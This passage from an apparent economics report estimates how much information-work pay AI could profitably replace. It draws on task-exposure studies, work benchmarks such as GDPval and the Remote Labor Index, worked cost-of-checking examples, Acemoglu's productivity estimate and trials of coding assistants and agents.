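Cognizant, a professional services company, published much higher figures. Angelo (2026) reports in *Fortune 500 firm updates AI price tag to $4.5 trillion* that the company revised its 2023 forecast after reviewing 18,000 tasks. Cognizant now estimates that AI could affect 93% of jobs in some way and shift $4.5 trillion of labour from people to machines. Average exposure was 39%, but AI could fully automate only 10% of tasks.

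If the $4.5 trillion is 39% of total wages, the total is about $11.5 trillion, which would be consistent with wages in the United States alone. Tasks that AI could fully automate would then account for about $1.15 trillion of the $4.5 trillion, assuming they pay as much per hour as other tasks. People would still be needed for the work that accounts for the remaining $3.35 trillion. Matt Sigelman, president of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market think tank, told Fortune that some of the disruption would take much longer than people assume.

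The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, estimated in November 2025 that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of American work hours, 44% through software agents and 13% through robots. An estimate for information work should exclude the 13% automated by robots.

The October 2026 estimate by Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño is the easiest to apply to information workers, because it gives results for the ILO's major occupational groups. Two Claude models from the AI company Anthropic rated every task, and the lower rating counted when they disagreed. Across 146 countries with 2.3 billion workers, 35.2% of task time was at least partly delegable to AI and 2.5% was fully delegable. China must be missing from the data, because the upper-middle-income countries included have only 615 million workers, fewer than China alone.

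Managers spend 82% of their task time on work that could be at least partly delegated to AI, compared with 70% for professionals, 64% for technicians and 78% for clerks. If managers are a third of the combined group of managers and technicians, the average for the world's 910 million information workers is about 72%. Even if all the work that could be fully delegated were in information jobs, which employ about a quarter of the world's workers, it would make up only about 10% of the work in those jobs.

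Information workers receive roughly $32 trillion each year. About $23 trillion of that pays for tasks that agents could at least partly do, and at most about $3 trillion pays for tasks they could finish. Agents would take over less than $23 trillion worth of work, because people would still do part of most tasks. If agents took over 74% of the time on those tasks, as with payroll clerks, the work they took over would be worth about $17 trillion, before subtracting the cost of the AI and of checking its work.

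The ratings also record why a task needs a person. In office occupations, the most common reason is that agents can't normally reach the systems, data or places the task requires. This affects 64–74% of task time across these groups. Employers can remove much of this barrier by connecting agents to their systems. They have less control over legal responsibility, which affects 45% of professionals' task time but only 11% of clerks'.

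| Estimate | Published | What it covers | Result | AI it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | March 2023 | US workers | 19% have at least half their tasks exposed | GPT-4 and software built on it |
| ILO | May 2025 | World's workers | 16.3% at medium exposure, 7.5% at high | Generative AI of early 2025 |
| Chopra and colleagues | October 2025 | US wages | 11.7% exposed | Tools in business use in 2025 |
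| McKinsey | November 2025 | US work hours | 57% automatable in theory | Agents and robots of late 2025 |
| Cognizant, reported by Angelo | March 2026 | Tasks in US job data | 39% average exposure, 10% fully automatable | AI of early 2026 |
| Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño | October 2026 | Task time in 146 countries | 35.2% at least partly delegable, 2.5% fully | Agents available in October 2026 |

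The 2023 ratings are largely out of date because they describe chatbots that answered in text. Current agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The 2025 estimates in the table also predate most of that progress.

Even the October 2026 ratings may understate what the agents they describe can do. The two Claude models judged full delegation most likely for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, and rated only 6% of database designers' work as fully delegable. AI models learn mostly from text written before their release, so they may underrate the newest systems. The definition of full delegation is also strict. A day-long programming task counts as only partly delegable if a colleague has to review and correct the agent's code before use.

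### Feasible work and observed use

People use AI for much less than it could do. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) compared the 2023 ratings with records of how people use Claude. AI could speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative work, but Claude covered only 33% of the computing and mathematical tasks.

Anthropic published the study and supplied the usage data. The company has an interest in the result because investors can read the gap between 33% and 94% as room for its sales to grow.

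The 33% is easy to misread as the share of computing work that AI does. The calculation has three steps:

1. Count a task as covered if the 2023 ratings call it feasible and enough work-related use of Claude appears in the records. The minimum is 100 observations, according to Mouchel and colleagues.
2. Give full weight to tasks that people hand over to Claude entirely, and half weight to tasks they do with its help.
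3. Average the results for each occupation, weighted by the time each task takes.

A task can therefore count as covered even if only a small minority of programmers use Claude for it, so 33% is too high a measure of how much work AI does. It is too low in other ways, because the records leave out ChatGPT and every other competing product, and assisted tasks get half weight. With that weighting, 33% coverage could mean that some people use Claude in tasks that fill up to 66% of working time.

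Coverage cannot exceed feasibility, because the first step excludes any task rated infeasible in 2023. The exclusion has had little effect so far, since such tasks made up only 3% of Claude use.

Coverage was highest for computer programmers, at 75%, and was 67% for data entry staff. About 30% of American workers had no coverage. Anthropic suggests that legal limits, missing software connections and the need for human checks hold back use. For example, authorising prescription refills was rated fully feasible in 2023 but does not appear in Claude's records.

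The feasible share of computing work is already 94%, so it can't rise much further. Better models will mostly change how much of each task AI can complete, which the 2023 scale doesn't measure.

### Tests on real work

Giving AI paid work and having experts judge the results is a more direct way to find out what it can do. OpenAI's test, GDPval, covers 44 mostly digital occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year in the United States, about a third of all American wages. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average and result in a product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck.

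For 220 of these tasks, other experts compared human and AI versions without being told which was which. The best of the seven models in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran newer models on GDPval tasks in September and found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

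The $3 trillion pays for whole jobs, while GDPval tests only tasks that a person can do alone at a computer with complete instructions, so multiplying 83% by $3 trillion would not give the pay that AI could replace. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on talking to other people, on company software or on a lot of unwritten knowledge. When they gave a model less background information, its results got worse. The expert judges agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

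AI agents score much lower on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues developed it at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The index consists of 240 projects that clients had bought from freelancers, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation and data analysis (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish. Human judges then decide whether a paying client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

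In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. According to The Decoder, by July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 16.1%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since then, so the best achievable score is probably higher now.

The 16.1% rate counts every project equally, whatever it cost. The 240 projects cost $144,000 in total, an average of $600, but the median was $200, according to Scale AI. A few expensive projects account for much of the total. If agents succeed more often on cheaper projects, they can do less than 16.1% of the work by value.

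Scores of 83% and 16.1% can both be right because they come from different models, tested at different times on different work. GDPval's tasks mostly end in office documents, which language models handle well, while many of the freelance projects require 3D models, building designs, video or audio. The freelance projects are also longer, averaging 25 hours.

A project's length matters because errors add up. Suppose an AI gets 83% of tasks right. If a project consists of ten such tasks, all of them have to be right, and errors are independent, the AI will complete only 16% of projects, which matches Fable 5's score by coincidence. A system that usually succeeds at short tasks can therefore usually fail at long ones. Modest improvements on each task can also produce large gains on whole projects. If the AI got 95% of tasks right, it would complete 60% of projects.

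Neither test covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful in practice as its scores on both improve. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores wouldn't mean that AI could automate a whole profession.

### Objections to the ratings

Critics of exposure scores object most often to the raters, who have usually never done the jobs they rate. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their human raters came from a narrow range of occupations. AI raters disagree widely with one another. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three newer models rated the same tasks on the 2023 scale, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest.

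The result can depend on which model researchers use and what they tell it. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño got a world figure of 35% from one Claude model and 51% from the other. When they told the stricter model that it was a coding agent, the share of sample tasks it rated at least partly delegable rose from 38% to 57%. Mouchel and colleagues gave their seven models news articles, job information and a procedure for finding the slowest part of each task. This cut their estimate of the number of Americans in highly exposed occupations from 69 million to 39 million.

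Occupations' rankings are much more stable than their scores. Across occupations, the October 2026 ratings correlate at 0.93 with those from 2023. A stable ranking is enough for deciding which occupations to study or support, but a dollar estimate depends on the scores themselves. Some of the agreement may exist only because the studies use the same American task list and similar AI raters.

Human raters gave a higher figure than the models in a study by Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño. A coauthor and a group of students rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers, and judged 46% of them at least partly delegable to AI, compared with 37% for the models. The models rated most of the 50 tasks that people considered fully delegable as only partly delegable, so the ratings differed mainly over whether someone needs to check the work.

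Job descriptions also leave things out. O*NET lists a payroll clerk's tasks, but not her knowledge of which manager always sends timesheets late. If a fifth of her paid time goes to unlisted work that AI can't do, an exposure score of 50% should be 40%. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that if tasks don't properly represent most work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Lund and colleagues report that AI raters disagree most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work, where unwritten knowledge matters a lot.

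When Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño replaced the American tasks with 8,229 skills from a European database, the stricter model's world figure rose only from 35% to 38%. The result therefore doesn't depend heavily on American job descriptions, but this is only a partial check because a list of skills can miss the same unwritten work.

Exposure scores also leave out how tasks depend on one another. Lund and colleagues describe research by Mert Demirer and others that models a job as a sequence of steps, in which AI takes over runs of neighbouring steps. Suppose two jobs each have six one-hour steps and AI can do three of them, so both jobs are 50% exposed. In the first job, the three steps come in a row, so a person checks the AI's work once, which takes 20 minutes, and AI saves 2 hours and 40 minutes. In the second, they alternate with human steps, so the person has to check three times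 and AI saves only 2 hours.

Raters can allow for some of this. Mouchel and colleagues told their models to judge each task by the part that takes the most time, so that a task that is mostly negotiation wouldn't count as exposed because of a short drafting step. This accounts for the steps within a task but not the links between tasks. The Remote Labor Index captures more of those links because an agent has to deliver a whole project, but it covers only work that one freelancer can do alone.

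## When replacing the work is cheaper than paying for it

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues found in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) that employers could profitably replace from 11% to more than 99% of the pay for visual tasks AI can do, depending mainly on whether each firm builds its own system or shares one with others. Most AI for information work is already a shared service, so whether it saves money more often depends on the cost of staff time spent checking its output and fixing mistakes.

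### The condition for one task

An employer saves money by giving a task to AI if:

> labour cost avoided > running the AI + setting it up + checking its output + correcting its errors

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) measures checking and correction as a share of the time a person would need to do the task alone. If that share is 40%, using AI is cheaper only if the AI itself, including its failed attempts, costs less than 60% of what the person would cost. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) calculates the cost of correction as the AI's error rate times the share of errors the checker catches times the cost of redoing the task.

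Suppose an American developer would need four hours to add a feature. Employing her costs an average of $178,200 a year for 1,900 hours of work, or $94 an hour, so the feature costs $376. With AI, she spends 15 minutes writing instructions ($24) and an hour checking the result ($94), and the AI costs $10. One result in five is so poor that she does the work again herself, which adds an average of $75. The total is $203, so the employer saves $173, or 46%.

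Her checking time and the AI's error rate change the saving much more than the price of the AI does:

| Share of results she has to redo | 30 minutes of checking | 1 hour | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $276 saved | $229 saved | $135 saved |
| 20% | $220 saved | $173 saved | $79 saved |
| 50% | $107 saved | $60 saved | $34 lost |

If the AI were free, each result would improve by only $10, and the worst case would still lose money.

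The table assumes she catches every error. If she caught 80% of them, she would spend $15 less on redoing work, but 4% of features would go out broken. At $1,000 of damage each, that would cost the employer an average of $40 per feature. Huang and colleagues point out that employees may not bear this cost, so they can have good reason to check less than their employer would want. In their model, a slightly weaker ability to spot errors can make someone stop checking, and the employer can end up worse off than before it had AI.

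Suppose a clerk costs $36 an hour and needs five minutes to enter an invoice, so entering each one costs $3.00. Connecting AI to the accounting system costs $20,000, and the firm processes 40,000 invoices before it replaces the system.

| Cost per invoice | One minute of checking | Four minutes of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Running the AI | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Setup | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Checking | $0.60 | $2.40 |
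| Redoing 5% of invoices | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Total | $1.35 | $3.15 |

The firm saves $1.65 an invoice if the clerk only glances at the result, and loses 15 cents if she compares every field with the original. If she spends one minute checking, an error rate of 30% instead of 5% would reduce the saving to 90 cents. Checking is a bigger obstacle for short tasks like this one, because reading a document carefully can take almost as long as typing it in. Developers can at least use automated tests to check code.

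The cost of checking also includes the whole period in which an undetected error could do harm, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). A wrong invoice may surface at the end of the month, but a mistake in a pension plan may take decades.

Whether the AI is cheaper than the clerk can also depend on the number of invoices. For a firm with only 4,000 invoices, setup alone would cost $5 per invoice, which is more than the clerk costs, however accurate the AI was.

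### Systems built for one firm

The best-known estimate of how much exposed pay is worth replacing depends mostly on setup costs. It comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), which covers computer vision, AI that interprets images. The researchers identified 414 visual tasks in US businesses outside farming, such as inspecting products or reading medical scans. They asked people who knew each job how accurate a worker has to be, estimated the five-year cost of a system that accurate, and compared it with the wages and benefits the system would replace.

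Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers earning $48,000 each. Checking ingredients takes about 6% of the bakers' time, so a camera system that did all of it would save roughly $14,000 a year. They estimate that a typical system costs $1,765,000 to engineer and $242,840 a year to maintain. Even their "bare-bones" system, with free data and computing, costs $165,000 up front and then $122,840 a year.

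Visual tasks account for 1.6% of US labour compensation in these businesses. Firms could profitably automate 23% of that, or 0.4% of all compensation. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* estimates that 80% of visual tasks could technically be automated, so cost rules out most of the automation that is technically possible.

The 23% estimate is fairly stable when one assumption changes at a time. Cheaper engineering or data, or a lower accuracy requirement, raises it to 33% at most, and doubling the value of the AI's work raises it to 30%. But the estimate rises to 49% with the bare-bones system and to 88% if one system could do each task for the whole economy. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that sellers would get close to 88% soon. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound scans, and sellers have to win over each customer separately.

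They also calculated that if systems became 50% cheaper every year, by 2026 it would be worth automating the tasks that account for half of the pay for visual work. If costs fell by 10% a year, that share would still be below half in 2042.

In office work, an employer that only wants letters drafted pays almost nothing for development, because AI companies train one language model and sell it to millions of customers. An employer that wants an agent to work inside its own systems still has to pay to connect it, as in the invoice example. The 23% figure is therefore probably too low for general office tasks, but more accurate for work that depends on a firm's own data and software.

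### Choosing how much of a task to automate

Svanberg and colleagues allowed firms only two choices, automating a task completely or leaving it to people. Li and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the earlier study, let firms automate part of it. The firm picks the level of AI accuracy that gives the lowest total:

> total cost = pay for the non-visual part of the task + pay for the visual work the AI leaves to people + cost of the AI

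A more accurate system leaves less work to people but costs more, and each further gain in accuracy is more expensive than the last. Suppose a system that does 80% of a job costs $100,000 a year, one that does 95% costs $200,000, and one that does all of it costs $600,000, however much work there is:

| Yearly pay for the work | Total cost without AI | AI does 80% | AI does 95% | AI does 100% | Cheapest choice |
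|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 | $205,000 | $600,000 | No AI |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 | $225,000 | $600,000 | 80% |
| $5 million | $5 million | $1.1 million | $450,000 | $600,000 | 95% |
| $50 million | $50 million | $10.1 million | $2.7 million | $600,000 | 100% |

The same technology is useless to the smallest employer and replaces everyone at the largest.

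Li and colleagues needed a way to convert accuracy into working time, and used entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a worker sorts returned parts into eight equally common types. Identifying a part is equivalent to answering three yes-or-no questions, since each answer halves the possibilities. If AI narrows the eight types to two, one question is left, so the AI has saved two-thirds of the time. In general:

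> share of visual labour saved = (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty after the AI) ÷ (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty the employer accepts)

The employer accepts some uncertainty because people make mistakes too. Li and colleagues asked 3,778 people how often workers get each task wrong, and set the required accuracy to match.

To find out how much accuracy costs, the researchers trained an image-recognition model in 80 configurations, varying the amount of data, the length of training, the size of the model and the number of categories. A medium system used four times as much data and five times as many training steps as a small one, and was 20 times as large. With two categories, the small system saved 80% of the labour and the medium one saved 91%. With 500 categories, the small system saved only 35% and the medium one 75%.

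Applied to American firms, the model divides the pay for work that computer vision could do like this:

| Who uses each system | Replaced in tasks AI does completely | Replaced in tasks AI does partly | Not replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 2.4% | 8.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole economy | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

Sharing a system within an industry group raises the replaced share to 96.7%. Even then, the replaced work accounts for less than 4% of all US labour compensation, because most work isn't visual. At this scale, AI would replace 24% of the working time of airport security screeners, whose images fall into a few categories, but only 6% for zoologists, who may have to tell hundreds of species apart.

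Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest choice in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results support this only for firms that build their own systems. When the whole economy shares a system, almost all of the pay that AI replaces is for tasks it does completely. The conclusion is therefore weakest for AI sold as a service, which is how most employers buy language models.

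But the shared results are an upper limit, because they leave out the cost of selling to each firm and adapting the system to its needs. The model also assumes that a person can carry on exactly where the AI stopped, but a radiologist who gets a shortlist of two diagnoses may still have to read the whole scan. The evidence that working time rises with uncertainty comes largely from experiments on reaction times and reading.

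The first study's 23% and the second's 10.8% measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that AI became less attractive. The second study counts only the visual part of each task, which reduces the savings available to pay for the engineering team. It also assumes that firms can automate part of a task, while the first assumes that they must automate all of it or none.

### Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy

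Acemoglu used the 23% in the most cited low estimate of AI's economic effect. He multiplied four numbers. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, replaced the first three with their own and kept his figure for labour's share:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's saving per task with newer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 48.7% |
| Share of exposed work worth giving to AI | 23% | 50% | 50% |
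| Labour saved on that work | 27% | 40% | 27% |
| Saving as a share of the wage bill | 1.2% | 12% | 6.6% |
| Labour's share of the cost of production | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 3.7% |

Acemoglu estimates from the first two numbers that AI will affect 4.6% of work within ten years. Saving 27% of the labour on that work would reduce the total wage bill by 1.2%. Labour is only part of the cost of production, so productivity would rise by 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year estimate to less than 0.55%, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn and AI may help less with harder ones.

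The 1.2% is the relevant result for an employer's payroll. Applied to American labour income of about $17 trillion, it gives savings of $0.2 trillion a year, compared with $2.0 trillion using Aghion and Bunel's numbers and $1.1 trillion using the newer inputs. These savings don't subtract what employers would pay for the AI, because the formula uses that cost only to decide which tasks qualify.

The 19.9% exposure figure comes from the outdated 2023 ratings. According to the October 2026 ratings, AI agents could do, at least in part, 48.7% of work in high-income countries. Using the newer figure would by itself more than double Acemoglu's result.

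His second number is weaker still, because he applies the cost of custom-built vision systems to all AI and holds that cost fixed for a decade. Aghion and Bunel take a different value from Svanberg and colleagues' projections. In those projections, about 50% of exposed work becomes worth automating within ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, as the cost of computing had been doing, and about 80% does if they halve every year.

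The 27% is the average of two early trials, in which AI made professionals 40% more productive at writing tasks and customer service staff 14% more productive. Aghion and Bunel added a trial with programmers (56%) and used a later, higher result for customer service (25%), which raises the average to 40%. All three trials tested assistants from 2023 or earlier. Agents can take over much more of a task, but ratings of what they could do don't measure actual savings.

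The second and third numbers can be checked together against the 2026 study of partial automation, because its results already count only the labour saved. Acemoglu's two numbers multiply to 6.2% of the pay for exposed work. Li and colleagues got 10.8% even for firms that build their own systems, and 96.7% for systems shared within an industry group. Their figures cover only visual work, but they suggest that 6.2% is too low for a technology that firms share.

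### Economists who expect far more

Aghion and Bunel's middle estimate is that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 0.68 percentage points, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Their full range is 0.07 to 1.24 points. They also used a simpler method, comparing AI with earlier technologies. If AI raised productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, annual growth would be 1.3 points higher. If it matched the American computing boom around 2000, the increase would be 0.8 points.

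According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic estimated a similar 0.7–1.8 percentage points a year from records of how people use Claude. That would add up to about 7–20% over ten years. People presumably use Claude most for the tasks where it helps most, so these records may overstate the saving on other tasks. Anthropic also benefits from a high estimate.

Other critics object to what Acemoglu left out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that he excluded the most important ways AI could affect growth. It says productivity growth could double even if AI's only effect were to make more fields of research rely on computing power. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast his forecast of less than 2% over a decade with predictions that the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year. In a model they helped build at the research organisation Epoch AI, automation led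 to rapid growth more easily than they had expected.

This is a strong objection to using 0.7% as a forecast of AI's total effect on the economy. It matters less for estimating how much of today's wage bill employers could save, because a new drug or material adds to output without replacing anyone's existing work. Faster research could still raise the saving by making AI cheaper and more accurate.

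### What AI costs to run

The best-known comparisons of AI's running cost with workers' pay differ about sevenfold on the cost of AI. Appenzeller and Li put it at $10,000 a year, or $50 a day over 200 working days. O'Laughlin and colleagues put the cost of an agent at $6–7 a day in February 2026, compared with $350–500 for the typical American knowledge worker.

Appenzeller and Li assumed that the developer pays for every token, the small piece of text by which AI companies charge. Each query sends the model 100,000 tokens at $15 per million and gets back 10,000 at $75 per million. That comes to $2.25, slightly less than their figure of $2.50. They add that coding platforms can reduce the bill by using cheaper models for some requests.

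The $6–7 looks like a $200 monthly subscription divided by 30 days; divided by 21 working days, it would be about $9.50. O'Laughlin and colleagues say the agent returns 10–30 times its cost, which implies it replaces very roughly 15–45% of the worker's day. They don't subtract the time the worker spends checking the agent's output, and the examples above suggest that time would cost far more than the subscription.

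Both comparisons predate the current models, which do more of the work in each session. On GDPval's seven-hour office tasks, Artificial Analysis counted 24 steps per task for GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, whereas Appenzeller and Li allowed 21 queries in a seven-hour day. If every step cost $2.50, a task would cost $60 with GPT-6 Astra and $150 with Fable 5.1, or $12,000–30,000 for 200 days at one task a day. These estimates are probably too high, because many steps use far fewer than 100,000 tokens, and they would fall in proportion to the price per token.

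Even $150 is less than a quarter of the $657 cost of seven hours of an American developer's time. For most American information work, the running cost of AI therefore won't determine whether replacement saves money.

### Where pay is low

The cost of running AI matters much more in countries where people earn less. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the most an employer can afford to spend on AI for a task is proportional to the wage. Checking the AI's work is cheaper where wages are low because local staff do it, but computing isn't, because AI companies charge for it in dollars.

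The table below uses this report's estimates of what developers cost and assumes they work 1,600 hours a year in the EU and 1,900 elsewhere. It also assumes that instructions, checking and corrections cost half as much as the labour avoided, as they did for the American developer.

| | Employer cost of seven hours | Most the AI can cost | Result if the AI costs $60 | Result if the AI costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
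| United States | $657 | $328 | 41% saved | 48% saved |
| European Union | $386 | $193 | 34% saved | 47% saved |
| China | $134 | $67 | 5% saved | 43% saved |
| India | $49 | $24 | Loss | 29% saved |

Cutting the cost of AI from $60 to $10 hardly changes the result for the United States, but in India it turns a loss into a saving. The replaceable share in poorer countries therefore depends heavily on the price of computing. Esposito and Zhang expect that price to rise with total demand, so heavy use by employers in rich countries could delay replacement elsewhere.

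Indian developers who work for foreign clients are at more risk of being replaced by AI than you would expect from their pay. A client that pays $40,000 a year for a developer spends about $147 for seven hours of her work, three times what her employer pays her. On the same assumptions, the client could profitably spend up to $74 on AI for that work. It might therefore replace her with AI at a price that no Indian company would pay to replace its own staff.

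Low pay reduces the number of people AI could profitably replace much more than it reduces the total pay it could replace. India has 14% of the world's software developers but accounts for only about 3% of what employers spend on them. The 57% of information workers who live outside rich countries receive 24% of the group's $32 trillion in labour income. Even if AI were too expensive to replace any of them, more than three-quarters of that income would still go to workers in rich countries, where AI might be cheap enough.

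## What has been measured so far in software and other office work

AI has made many software developers faster, but there is little sign that employers as a group spend less on them. American employers had more developers in early 2026 than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In other office work, the clearest change is that employers hire fewer young people for the jobs most exposed to AI. This drop in hiring lowers payrolls slowly, and AI is only one possible cause of it.

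### Early trials of coding assistants

In 2022, Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers to write the same small web server in JavaScript. About half had GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and the others took 161. That is a 55.8% cut in time, which means output per hour rose by 126%. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) wrongly describes it as a 55.8% increase in productivity. Everyone wrote a standard program from scratch, which suits an assistant well. Most of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

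Trials in real jobs found smaller gains. Cui and colleagues randomly chose which of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company got Copilot. Those who got it completed 26% more tasks than those who didn't. The gain varied by employer, and a separate analysis found that weekly pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) rose by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft but only 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

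Developers who complete 26% more tasks in the same hours spend 21% less labour on each task. The saving in pay would be smaller, because junior developers, who earn less, gained most. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), senior developers who knew their codebase showed little or no measurable improvement.

### METR's trials

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran the best-known trial with experienced developers between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer), but the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

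The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people who knew their projects very well. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
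| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the newer results rules out zero effect, but METR thinks both probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

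A trial can miss much of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 2.5 hours out of 10, or 25%. If she leaves out three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the researchers measure a saving of one hour out of seven, or 14%.

Agents also make time harder to measure, because developers often do something else while an agent works. METR is therefore redesigning the study and considers its latest data only very weak evidence of how much AI helps.

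### Coding agents at Microsoft

The largest study of agents covers tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that developers run by typing commands. They predicted how many pull requests the engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January would have merged without it, based on those engineers' earlier records and on colleagues who never used the tools. Over the next four months, the engineers merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval of 14.5–33.7%.

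The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the drop could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the calculation with a false start date in October 2025, they found no effect, which makes it less likely that early users were already pulling ahead before they started. The engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so the 24% gain is on top of any gain from those.

But Microsoft didn't assign the tools at random. Engineers who were quick to try them may also have changed how they worked in other ways, and the estimate leaves out people who rarely merge code. In a second comparison, of each engineer's own weeks, engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days and 50% more in weeks when they used them on at least five. Some of that difference may arise because engineers use the tools more when they have more coding to do.

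A merged pull request is also an imperfect unit of output. An engineer who splits one change into three triples her count without producing more software. Some engineers told Microsoft that they now took on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which adds to output but doesn't replace labour the company was paying for. The three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two tools.

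If the 24% were a true gain in output, the same work would need 19% less labour, which would save about $34,500 a year on an American developer who costs $178,200. Heavy use of AI could cost more than that. John Loeber, a software entrepreneur quoted in Noahpinion's *How much more software do we really need*, wrote that his company would struggle to use more than $5,000 of AI per engineer per month, or $60,000 a year. According to a Fortune report cited by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, the heaviest AI user at Meta used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost over $1.4 million.

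Other studies that track developers' AI use directly found that merged pull requests rose by anywhere from a few percent to over 60%. Results vary partly because of how researchers measure productivity. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures across the research, while a typical study uses about five. They conclude that AI assistants can help, but the evidence doesn't support a single answer for all settings.

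### Why time saved on a task is not pay saved

Developers spend much of their time on work other than writing code, such as agreeing what to build, reviewing and testing. Dubach puts writing code at 25–35% of the work of producing software. If AI doubled the speed of writing code and left the rest unchanged, the same software would take 12.5–17.5% less time, and the same staff could produce 14–21% more.

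Suppose a team of ten American developers costs $1,782,000 a year and spends 30% of its time writing code:

1. AI halves the time spent writing code, which frees 15% of the team's hours.
2. Reviewing the extra code takes 5% of the hours, leaving 10%, or the equivalent of one developer.
3. If the company doesn't replace the next person who leaves, it saves $178,200.
4. AI for the other nine costs $10,000 each, or $90,000, so the net saving is $88,200, or 5% of the original payroll.

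If the company keeps all ten developers, its payroll stays the same and AI adds $100,000 to its costs. The company may still gain if the extra hours produce something customers will pay for, but that gain is additional revenue rather than a labour saving. A coding tool that halves the time for a task can therefore save 5% of payroll or none of it, depending on whether the company reduces its number of developers.

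Agents can now do some of the testing and planning too, so the 30% is not a permanent limit. But in Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), users still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. About 30% of software workers' sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests. Many successful sessions leave no such evidence, so some of the other 70% also succeeded. Anthropic can't tell whether anyone later used the code.

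Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect the company's AI use to more useful features for customers, according to Noahpinion. EntelligenceAI, a startup with data on more than 2,000 companies, found that only 18% of their spending on AI coding went into products that reached users. The other 82% could include experiments and internal tools, so it wasn't necessarily wasted, but the finding is a poor basis for assuming that more AI-written code means lower costs.

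### GitLab's $750 billion

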